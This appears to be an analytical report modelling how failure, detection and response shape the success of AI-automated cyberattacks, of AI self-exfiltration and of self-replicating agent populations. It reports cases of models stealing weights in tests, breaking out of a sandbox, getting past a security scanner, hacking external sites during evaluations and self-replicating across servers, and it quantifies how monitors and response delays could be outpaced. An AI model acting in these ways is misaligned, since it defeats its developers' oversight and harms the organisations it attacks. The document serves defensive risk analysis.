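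Automated attacks should be fairly easy to link to one another. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation in October 2026 that put at least 19 organisations through the same process and produced a report on each in the same format. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. A defender who recognises those traces at one company can warn others.

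Warnings can take months, though. The FBI issued an alert about one such tool, ARTEX, on 13 November 2026, but criminals had been using it since at least August. *Greig (2026), in CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published its own advisory at the end of November, after responding to attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The hacker who attacked the online shops broke into more than 100 sites in only about three weeks. AWS also warns that lists of known attack tools have limited value because legitimate security testers use many of the same tools.

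An AI provider can act sooner because it may see one customer attacking many organisations at once, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each ban could stop an attacker's attempts against every target, including organisations that have noticed nothing.

But a ban ends the campaign only if the attacker has no other model to use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who ran a campaign on DeepSeek and had set up four other Chinese models. The attacker in the firewall campaign used at least two commercial AI services. The BOSSAI operator switched to weaker models on rented hardware, where no AI provider could monitor the requests, after commercial models refused to carry out attacks.

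In such cases, the ban or refusal lowers s but doesn't end the campaign. If the hacker who attacked the online shops had switched to a model with half the success rate and the same cost per attempt, each success would have cost about $100 instead of $50. That increase would hardly deter a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars from each victim, but it might deter one if most of the hacked sites contain nothing worth selling.

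### How long a cost estimate lasts

Running costs can fall quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that the price of a million output tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates, fell from $60 with OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 to $8 with its newer o3 five months later. A similar price cut would reduce Irregular's $965 to $129. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts so that readers can update the cost themselves.

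Cheaper computing helps attackers most when they lose no assets in failed attempts. In the earlier example with $500 assets, the same price cut would lower the expected cost per success only from about $6,700 to $5,900. An evaluator who tracks only token prices would therefore overestimate how much cheaper such attacks have become.

Lower costs can also expose new victims to attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to run an entire extortion attack for about $0.70. The paper argues that gangs have concentrated on large organisations because attacks required skilled staff and expensive preparation, and that automation would make smaller victims profitable. At $0.70 per run, even a 1% success rate would mean spending only $70 on computing per success, though a laboratory prototype provides little evidence of how often real victims would pay.

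The cost per success has not fallen with every new model. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more of its long scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Irregular then found that successful attempts cost much less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That comparison leaves out failed attempts, so it does not give Astra's expected cost per success.

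Irregular's results for Astra also suggest that attackers who target one well-defended system have gained less than those who target many weak ones. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. In tests of evading detection by security tools, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

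## Can an AI afford to fail at copying itself out of its developer's systems?

A spy with one stolen login for the only network worth entering may not get a second attempt if the first fails. An AI system that tries to copy out its own weights is even more exposed, because it has only one target, and the company guarding that target also owns the computers the AI runs on, logs what it does and can switch it off.

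All copies of a model share the same weights, so a developer that catches one copy has a reason to withdraw the rest. A human attacker who loses access to one AI model can often switch to another, as the BOSSAI operator did, but a model has no substitute for its own weights. If the developer withdraws it for good, the campaign is over, even if the model has collected money or passwords.

A successful copy, by contrast, may be impossible to undo. Once the weights are on computers the developer doesn't control, the developer can't delete them, and whoever holds them can make more copies. A chance of success that would be tolerable for an ordinary theft may therefore be too high here.

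Models have made such attempts in tests. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. When testers left the model no ethical way to preserve itself and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, it sometimes took extreme actions, such as trying to steal its weights. These actions were rare and hard to elicit, but more common than in earlier models. The tests show that a model may try under pressure, but they don't measure s or c against real defences. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists self-exfiltration as one of six routes to serious harm.

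### What more copies change

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of leading the developer to stop every copy at once. Both figures are invented. The ceiling on the chance of eventual success is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 4.8%

The number of copies, N, does not appear in this formula because the result depends only on whether a success or a noticed failure comes first in the sequence of attempts. A thousand copies get through the sequence a thousand times faster than one copy, but have the same chance of success.

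If the developer responds late, N matters, because the other copies keep trying in the meantime. The number of further attempts they make is

d = N × (attempts per copy per day) × (delay in days)

As before, the overall chance of success is the ceiling plus the remaining probability multiplied by pass@d. The table assumes that each copy makes one attempt every 100 days on average.

| Copies | Average time to success or shutdown, if the response is immediate | Chance of success, immediate response | One-hour delay | Five-and-a-half-hour delay |
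|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 4.8% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 69 minutes | 4.8% | 8.7% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 7 minutes | 4.8% | 37% | 90% |

OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours on 19 July 2026, and its new rules allow one hour. A developer that runs ten times as many copies has to respond ten times as fast to keep the added risk the same.

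The last two columns probably overstate the benefit of numbers, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places.

A large fleet also produces behaviour too rare to show up in most tests. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. The same arithmetic would apply if a model tried to send its weights instead of a test string. If a defender had only a 5% chance of noticing each of 100 weekly attempts, it would still notice at least one in more than 99% of weeks.

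### Moving a terabyte

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte. Copying them takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second.

The slower transfer gives defenders far more time. If there is a 10% chance each hour that someone notices the copying and cuts the connection, a 28-hour transfer has about a 5% chance of finishing. A 100-second transfer would almost certainly finish. Slowing the transfer therefore reduces s, because defenders can stop attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

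An interrupted transfer may also leave the AI with nothing. A language model passes every input through all its layers in turn, so a copy with only half the weights may be useless, whereas a thief can still use half of a customer database. The partial copy is valuable only if a later attempt can supply the rest.

Slow transfers can make a large fleet a disadvantage for the AI. The table treats attempts as brief, but if one copy needs 28 hours, the developer may detect another copy's failed attempt before the transfer finishes. With 1,000 copies and the same invented rates, about 12 other attempts would end during the transfer, and the chance that the developer noticed none of them would be about 7%. With 10,000 copies, that chance would be close to zero. Early detection protects the developer only if it stops every copy, or at least all outbound traffic, after the first alarm.

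In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun using the size of the weights as a defence. Its "egress bandwidth controls" limit how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are stored, and its security systems can block the traffic if unusual volumes suggest theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an intruder who has compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. In doing this work, the company also had to find out how data was leaving those systems, which improved its detection more generally.

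The announcement gives no figure for the limit. It describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, but these mainly target sophisticated criminals and other non-state thieves. A traffic limit should slow a model as much as a human thief, but a model already working inside the company may start with access that an outsider would have to steal. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said the first version of its protections would almost certainly not be perfect.

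A limit on traffic slows an AI's attempt to copy itself out, but this helps only if someone detects the attempt in time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks and included Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them. An outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors were people and took no weights, but two weeks is long enough to copy a terabyte twelve times at 10 megabytes a second. If an AI's copying went undetected for that long, a fast response after discovery would come too late to stop it.

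### Would a discovery end the campaign?

The 4.8% ceiling holds if 20% of failures lead to a permanent stop. If the developer instead discovers 20% of failures but permanently stops the model after only half of those discoveries, c is 10% and the ceiling rises to 9.2%. If only one discovery in ten leads to a permanent stop, the ceiling is 34%.

Anthropic is fairly optimistic about both detection and response. In its August 2026 risk report, it argues that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend, would probably attempt serious harm many times, that monitoring would catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then be likely to prevent the harm. It also argues that it would probably catch a model attempting self-exfiltration and limit the damage.

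The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is sceptical of both steps. An early sign of an escape attempt might look much like the misbehaviour that developers already "detect and tolerate", in which case the company would detect it without recognising what it was. thezvi also points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. Most of those runs were presumably harmless, so the number is weak evidence about c, but the episode counts against the assumption that monitoring would catch one of the first attempts.

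The Qwen case shows that a discovery can remain ambiguous even when everyone can see what the model did. The model wrote that it would use no external tools, then tried to upload the string. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the findings at first raised concerns about data leaving companies' own systems. Outside researchers thought the model had more likely picked up a habit in training, perhaps from practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's servers. Some also objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was very hard to assign intention.

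A developer can pause a model before deciding whether the upload was deliberate. But it needs some view on that before deciding whether to abandon the model, which may have cost a great deal to train and may be doing useful work. A small correction might be enough if the upload was a habit from training, but it might teach the model very little if the upload was a deliberate attempt to get out.

Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to prefer the milder explanation of a failed escape attempt. thezvi expects that if a model crossed one of a developer's risk thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. But he also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it has crossed no formal threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. On this view,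 the risk is mostly in unclear cases, and a first failed escape attempt could easily be one of them.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. It did not plan to release its strongest model, known as Model 2. Withholding the model from release offers little protection against self-exfiltration, because Anthropic was keeping it for internal use and the weights are on Anthropic's own systems.

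### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, provides the best public test of the two views. It describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

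In one evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, under which participants submit their results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After searching for an hour, it found a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results. They were harmless. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not take the results back, because other participants had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

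In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model got past the scanner on a later one. It said both to the user and in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner, so the evidence was much clearer than in the Qwen case.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, as the optimists would expect. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

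OpenAI then restored limited access, as the sceptics would expect. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and it has since been tuning them to interrupt work less often. It says this does not weaken them.

The model that came back worked under different conditions from the one OpenAI had paused, so neither view fully describes this outcome. In the invented example, if a developer restored an unchanged model after the first discovery, the chance of eventual success would rise from 4.8% to 9.4%, because the model would in effect get a second campaign. If new safeguards cut s to 0.1% and raised c to 50%, the second campaign would add only about 0.2 percentage points. A temporary pause can therefore protect almost as well as a permanent shutdown if the safeguards change s and c by that much.

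OpenAI has limited evidence that its new safeguards work. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases is more relevant to self-exfiltration than that rating suggests. The model found that a machine it had been using was gone, and without good reason began logging in to others belonging to the same user. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to reach machines belonging to other employees. A model that wanted to steal weights would probably have to explore the network like this first.

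OpenAI also says it has not observed any serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. The same day, it realised that agents in its cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier without anyone at the company noticing. Its statement about the restored model may well be correct, but without a value for c, several weeks with no serious circumvention observed are weak evidence.

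None of these incidents involved an attempt to copy weights. A developer might react much more strongly to one that did, especially if the model had written down what it was trying to do. OpenAI's decision shows how one company handled clear evidence of moderately serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to signs of an escape attempt, whether clear or ambiguous.

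### What retraining can leave behind

Another problem with retraining a model on the attempts its developer caught is that the developer catches conspicuous attempts most often, so the training may remove those and leave the rest.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts in a given period. Ten are conspicuous, each with a 50% chance of detection, and ten are quiet, each with a 2% chance. Of every 26 attempts the developer catches, about 25 will be conspicuous. The table compares two possible results of retraining on the caught attempts, with s = 1% throughout.

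| | Attempts in the period | Average c | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 26% | 3.7% |
| Retraining removes 90% of conspicuous attempts and no quiet ones | 11 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Retraining removes 90% of both | 2 | 26% | 1.7% |

The developer sees far fewer incidents in both the second and third rows. In the second, the chance of an escape has doubled, even though the model misbehaves about half as often. In the third, the chance has halved. The developer therefore cannot tell from the number of incidents alone whether an escape has become more or less likely.

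OpenAI has some evidence for the better result. It found that improving the model's scores on evaluations built from real incidents made it safer in actual use. Training the model to remember its instructions is also less likely to cause the selection problem than punishing particular acts, since a model that has forgotten a restriction may break it quietly or conspicuously. But OpenAI can measure safer behaviour only by the misbehaviour it detects. Its replay test has the same weakness, because it used situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved.

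Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models that attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations. Anthropic tested whether newer models would repeat this behaviour in a simulated version of the scenario. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They may therefore behave well in a real environment, but the test doesn't establish how they would act if they believed the stakes were real, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

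Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning has a related weakness, which thezvi raises. If training penalises a model for what it writes, the model may learn to omit the incriminating part and continue the behaviour. The developer would then be less able to catch the next attempt.

A developer could reduce the problem by keeping one detection method out of training and using it only to check the others. Suppose the main monitor finds 40 attempts and the separate method finds 30, with 20 found by both. The separate method has found half of the main monitor's 40, so if the two work independently, it has probably found about half of all attempts. That puts the total at about 60, of which about 10 escaped both. If the quietest attempts are hard for both methods to detect, which seems likely, the true total will be higher.

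## Can a population of self-replicating agents survive its own failures?

An AI system that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself can survive the loss of any one copy. If a cloud company closes the account that a copy runs on, or a hacked company wipes the server hosting it, the other copies can keep running. The campaign ends only when the last copy stops, so its survival depends on what happens to the whole population of running copies.

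Failures still matter because each one may eliminate a copy. The population lasts only if it gains copies faster than it loses them to failures and other causes.

### Births and removals

Suppose each copy makes λ new copies a week on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of μ per copy per week. If λ is no greater than μ, the population will eventually die out. If λ is greater than μ, the population can grow, but chance losses early on may still wipe it out.

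Let x be the chance that a population starting from one copy dies out. Either defenders remove that copy first, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or it makes a second copy first, with probability λ/(λ + μ). If there are two copies, both lines have to die out, which has probability x². Therefore

x = μ/(λ + μ) + x² × λ/(λ + μ)

When λ is greater than μ, the solution that applies is x = μ/λ. If the population starts from n copies, all n lines have to die out, so

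chance of dying out from n copies = (μ/λ)^n

With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the chance that the population dies out is 50% from one copy, 3% from five and 0.1% from ten. Defenders who remove half the copies every week or so may therefore stop a population that has just started, but they have almost no chance of stopping one that has reached ten copies. The average population size doesn't show how often populations die out. At these rates, populations that start from one copy average about 148 copies after ten weeks, even though roughly half of them have died out by then.

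The ratio λ/μ works like the reproduction number R₀ in epidemiology, where a disease can spread widely only if each case causes more than one other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies R₀ to misbehaviour that spreads from one agent's session to another without changing the model's weights. A population can therefore grow by recruiting agents that are already running. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count both recruits and new copies, as long as each can help to add more. Their example of recruitment is the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

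### When failures remove copies

Failed attempts to replicate affect μ. For a population, c becomes the chance that a failed attempt leads to the removal of the copy that made it. If each copy makes a attempts a week, it produces a × s new copies, and its failures cause a(1 − s)c removals. Other causes, such as a routine security check, add μ₀. The population can grow only if

a·s > μ₀ + a(1 − s)c

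If μ₀ is zero, the attempt rate a cancels out and the condition becomes c < s/(1 − s). At s = 5%, growth is impossible once c exceeds about 5.3%, however often the copies try, because more attempts raise successes and removals in the same proportion. The single-campaign formula gives an equivalent threshold, which is that a copy must have more than a 50% chance of succeeding before it is caught. Otherwise it is not more likely to replace itself than to disappear.

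Copies also have to work quickly because they can be removed for other reasons. If every detection leads to removal, Mandiant's median detection time of 14 days for real intrusions corresponds to about 0.35 removals per copy per week. With that value for μ₀ and s = 5%, the population needs at least the following number of attempts to grow.

| c | Attempts each copy must make per week |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
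| 1% | 9 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 5% | 140 |
| 5.3% or more | Growth is impossible |

A copy that made only one attempt a week, perhaps to attract less attention, would take 20 weeks on average to produce another copy but would last only about three weeks. Spacing out attempts is much safer for a single intruder who needs one success than for a population that has to keep replacing its losses.

If s is above 50%, no value of c can stop growth, because successes would outnumber failures even if every failure removed a copy. Defenders would then have to lower s, remove copies for reasons other than failed attempts, or find a way to stop many copies at once.

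### RepliBench

Applying the growth condition requires a value for s. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, was an early attempt to measure the abilities s depends on, using 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the families, and on nine families when tested at the hardest level.

Models were good at renting computers through cloud companies' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but always failed an identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected the results on identity checks to improve, because better image generators had come out since the test.

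RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately, so its pass@10 scores can overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. If replication needs four steps, each with a pass@10 of 50%, an agent that can try every step ten times has about a 6% chance of completing all four. With only one try at each step, its chance is about one in 50,000. The real figure depends on which steps allow another try. An agent can repeat a failed software installation, but a cloud company that has seen a forged identity document may close the account.

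AISI used the results mainly as evidence of what models cannot do. A model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate, but one that can do each part separately might still fail to combine them. The scores are now old. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI put success on its replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023, and said no model had tried to replicate without being asked.

### Palisade's replication tests

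In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American security lab, told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task. Its last column applies the growth condition with no other removals.

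| Model and target | Successes | s | Growth is impossible if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 9 of 47 | 19% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 10 of 114 | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third stage | 6 of 94 | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 16 of 48 | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, first target | 12 of 36 | 33% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first target | 29 of 36 | 81% | No limit |

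The two results at the bottom are for Claude and GPT, which installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' weights. After Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, the next attacker would be a Qwen model with Qwen's success rate. Claude's 81% is therefore a good measure of how well it can start a population, but it is little evidence of whether that population would grow.

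The Qwen models copied themselves, and their copies attacked new targets. In the longest test, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working.

Each stage used targets with different flaws, so the lower success rates at later stages do not show that copies lose ability. Refusal rates also varied, from zero at the second stage to 78% at the third. A refusal does not raise c, because the copy has done nothing for a defender to notice, but it wastes a turn. If a population's copies refused 78% of the time, a would fall by more than three quarters, and the copies might replicate too slowly to replace those removed.

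Nobody tried to remove the copies. The targets had no intrusion detection, no limits on repeated requests and no software to block attacks. Each had one planted flaw and stored a login that an intruder could use to take over the machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The agents also did not have to work out which machine to attack. The tests therefore measured s under easy conditions, with c and μ₀ at zero.

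Their logs still contain some evidence about c. Across the three stages, Qwen3.5-122B failed 230 times without refusing, and in 202 of those failures it had already gained full control of the target. It left behind about eight compromised machines for every working copy it made. In 22 cases, it had transferred the model's weights but never got the copy to respond. These late failures would give a real defender much more to find than a failed login.

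It is less certain whether the defender would recognise them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an outside expert from the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the size of modern models made replication less immediately worrying. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. But a copy can run only on a machine with powerful graphics chips, and companies that own such machines often move models between them, so a population's traffic may stand out least on the machines it needs.

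*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a different replication test, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the services that an agent has to keep running. This gives the agent a reason to replace lost copies. The shutdowns follow a timetable instead of responding to failures, so the test includes μ₀ but still leaves out c.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

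Palisade also built a public simulator that chains its measured success rates and times. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that a simulated population started by Opus reached 13,000 copies within twelve hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade describes this as an upper limit, not a realistic forecast.

The number of copies depends heavily on their success rate. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and passes 13,000 after 16 rounds, or twelve hours. The simulator therefore seems to give every copy Claude's success rate, although the copies in the tests were Qwen models. At Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, there would be about 16 copies after the same 16 rounds, and at its third-stage rate of 6%, there would be two or three.

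Growth would slow further if some failures also removed a copy from the population. At s = 19%, if a quarter of failures did so (c = 25%), the population would shrink slightly each round instead of growing. At s = 81%, the same c would reduce the total after twelve hours from about 13,000 to 8,700, which would help a defender little.

Targets would also run out. Air and colleagues think the hardest part outside a laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Defenders could therefore stop growth by repairing machines, without finding any copies. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time (s) when every machine has the flaw, and a failed attempt leads to the loss of a copy 5% of the time (c). The population can grow, because c would have to exceed 11% to prevent it. If owners repair 60% of the machines and the copies cannot tell which, s falls to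 4% and the population shrinks. Partial repair did little in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, because a single attacker could keep looking until it found the server that still had the flaw. It is more useful against a population, because each attempt on a repaired machine puts a copy at risk.

### Larger groups may succeed more often

So far s has not depended on the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka consider agents that share their discoveries, which gives a larger group a better chance of success. In their example, a group of 16 shrinks because it succeeds in 10% of its joint attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling in size removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, so a group of more than about 463 grows. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

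A tester who ran the model with up to 16 agents would see only decline. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cyber tasks cover at most 16 agents, although the company has used about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how the success rate changes.

They call their model a toy theory, and its threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving the gain from collaboration would raise the threshold from 463 to about 13,400, and doubling it would lower the threshold to 86. The model also assumes that a population loses the same share of its members whatever its size. If losses were a quarter higher, the threshold would be about 2,900, so a defender who notices large groups only slightly more often than small ones could cancel much of the benefit of working together.

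### Running out of money and accounts

A population can lose copies even if no one is looking for them, because a copy on rented hardware stops running when the money runs out. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1–2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B (roughly $170–340 a week) and $5–8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B (roughly $840–1,340 a week).

Making a new copy costs much less than keeping it running. At $1.50 an hour, with hour-long attempts and s = 5%, the expected cost per success is $30, while running the new copy costs about $250 a week. The expected cost per success is a good estimate of what a criminal pays to break into a shop, but it leaves out nearly all of the expense of a population on rented computers.

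A population of agents pays no rent on hacked computers, but the owners can take them back at any time, and may look for an intruder if the electricity bill rises or other programs slow down. The population can rent computers instead, but it loses them if its income falls below the rent. Failed attempts increase both risks. A victim who notices a failed break-in may trace it to the hacked machine it came from, and a bank that stops a fraudulent payment may freeze the account that was to receive it, leaving less money for rent.

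Whether copies share an account also affects how many of them a single failure can stop. A hundred copies that each cost $1.50 an hour to run need about $25,000 a week. If they share one account, the copies that earn money can support the others for a while, but a freeze on that account will stop them all once their prepaid hours run out. If each has its own account, a freeze stops only one copy, but a copy that earns too little one week gets no help from the others.

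### Stopping many copies at once

Freezing a shared account can cause a common-cause shutdown. So can repairing the one flaw that all the copies use to break in. Growth then stops at once, and ordinary removals eliminate the remaining copies. A cloud company might also find that many copies share the same software and close all their accounts in an afternoon.

The formula (μ/λ)^n assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time and independently, so it greatly overstates how much extra copies help when one event can stop many of them at once. If there is a 5% chance each week that something stops every copy, a population has at most a 7% chance of lasting a year (0.95^52). With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, ten copies have a 99.9% chance of never dying out through separate removals, but their chance of lasting the year is still no more than 7%.

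Growth may also raise this risk. In an invented example with s = 5%, c = 1% and no other removals, a population fails about 23 times for every copy it gains. If one failure in 100,000 leads a defender to a weakness that all the copies share, and the defender acts at once, the population has a 79% chance of reaching 1,000 copies but only a 10% chance of reaching 10,000. As with self-exfiltration, working faster helps the copies only if defenders respond late.

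Defenders are quite likely to respond late. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, compared with a median detection time of 10 days in an older edition of Mandiant's report. They argue that copies would appear faster than people could investigate them. This is true of the first few copies on poorly defended machines, but less clear for a population of thousands, whose failures would reach many defenders, some of whom respond in minutes.

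### Would dispersed agents be hard to shut down?

METR's 2024 essay on the rogue replication threat model argued that agents dispersed across many places would be hard to shut down. The case is strongest if the population splits into groups with separate accounts, suppliers and methods, so that discovering one group reveals nothing about the others. If ten such groups each have a 5% chance of being shut down each week, the chance that at least one lasts a year is about 51%, compared with 7% for a single group. If surviving groups can also found new ones, each group behaves like a copy in the birth-and-removal model. When groups found a new one every ten weeks and last twenty weeks on average, the population has the same odds of survival as with λ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

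Borders also make a population of copies harder to shut down. Palisade's Qwen agent crossed three continents as easily as it would have moved between neighbouring machines, but an investigator would have needed help from four countries. If the copies run a model that anyone can download, its developer cannot withdraw it either.

But a population that divides into separate groups to become harder to detect would struggle to stay large and cooperative. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents succeed more often because they share what they find through a common channel, and groups that cut themselves off from each other lose that advantage. In their example, a group needs more than 463 members to grow, so 1,000 agents could form at most two groups that would survive. The agents at OpenAI did work together through a common channel, a message board on one server, and OpenAI stopped them all by blocking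 one evaluation.

The supply of computing power also limits how large a population can become. It may be easier to stop criminals from buying thousands of powerful chips than to stop them from earning money, because only a few companies sell or rent chips in large numbers. Those companies would become more careful as the problem grew. This limit matters more for a rogue population trying to rival a major AI company than for a few hundred copies, which could run on hacked or cheaply rented machines for a long time. METR's claim that the agents would be hard to eliminate could therefore be true even if they never became powerful.

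METR has since judged that agents of February and March 2026 were not ready for the easier version of the task. According to its assessment, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, they could not have made a rogue deployment inside a company "robust to a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down". METR added that the risk could increase rapidly. The assessment covers agents on a company's own computers, where one organisation controls everything, so it does not show how the same agents would do outside. Better models have also come out since.

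Developers have given replication less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These changes give companies less reason to measure s, though they don't make replication less likely. No rule has ever required companies to measure c for copies outside their control.

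If a dispersed population survived ordinary removals, governments would have few ways to stop every copy at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI sent to deal with the rogue one. The first two would harm many people who depend on the same electronics and networks. The weekly chance of a common-cause shutdown therefore depends on how much damage a government is willing to do as well as on what is technically possible, and it may stay close to zero until the population is causing a catastrophe.

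Governments might also hesitate because they do not know who they are fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a population doubles about every ten days, so if officials took a month to find out, they would face about eight times as many copies.

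## What lasting harm can a failed attempt do?

When a defender shuts down a campaign after a failed attempt, the actor can no longer reach its goal, but the attempt's side effects remain. These are the changes it made to the world apart from reaching the goal, such as deleting user accounts, as one agent did in StealthBench, or crashing a server, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Because side effects do harm even when the attempt fails, a lower chance of success does not automatically mean a lower risk.

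### Adding up the harm

The expected harm of a campaign has two parts:

expected harm = P(success) × harm of success + expected number of failures × harm per failure

P(success) is the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds, and the harm per failure is the average across all failed attempts. The harm of success includes any side effects of the successful attempt.

At s = 5%, the expected number of failures drops from 19 without detection to about 6.6 when c = 10%. That is about 34% of the earlier number, and the chance of success also drops to 34%. Terminal detection reduces both parts of the formula by the same proportion, because the ratio of expected failures to the chance of success is (1 − s)/s for any c.

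That ratio determines when many small harms outweigh one large one. The table's last column gives the point at which a campaign's failures do as much expected harm as its success.

| s | Failures for each success | Harm per failure at which the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% of the harm of a success |
| 5% | 19 | 5% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 150% |

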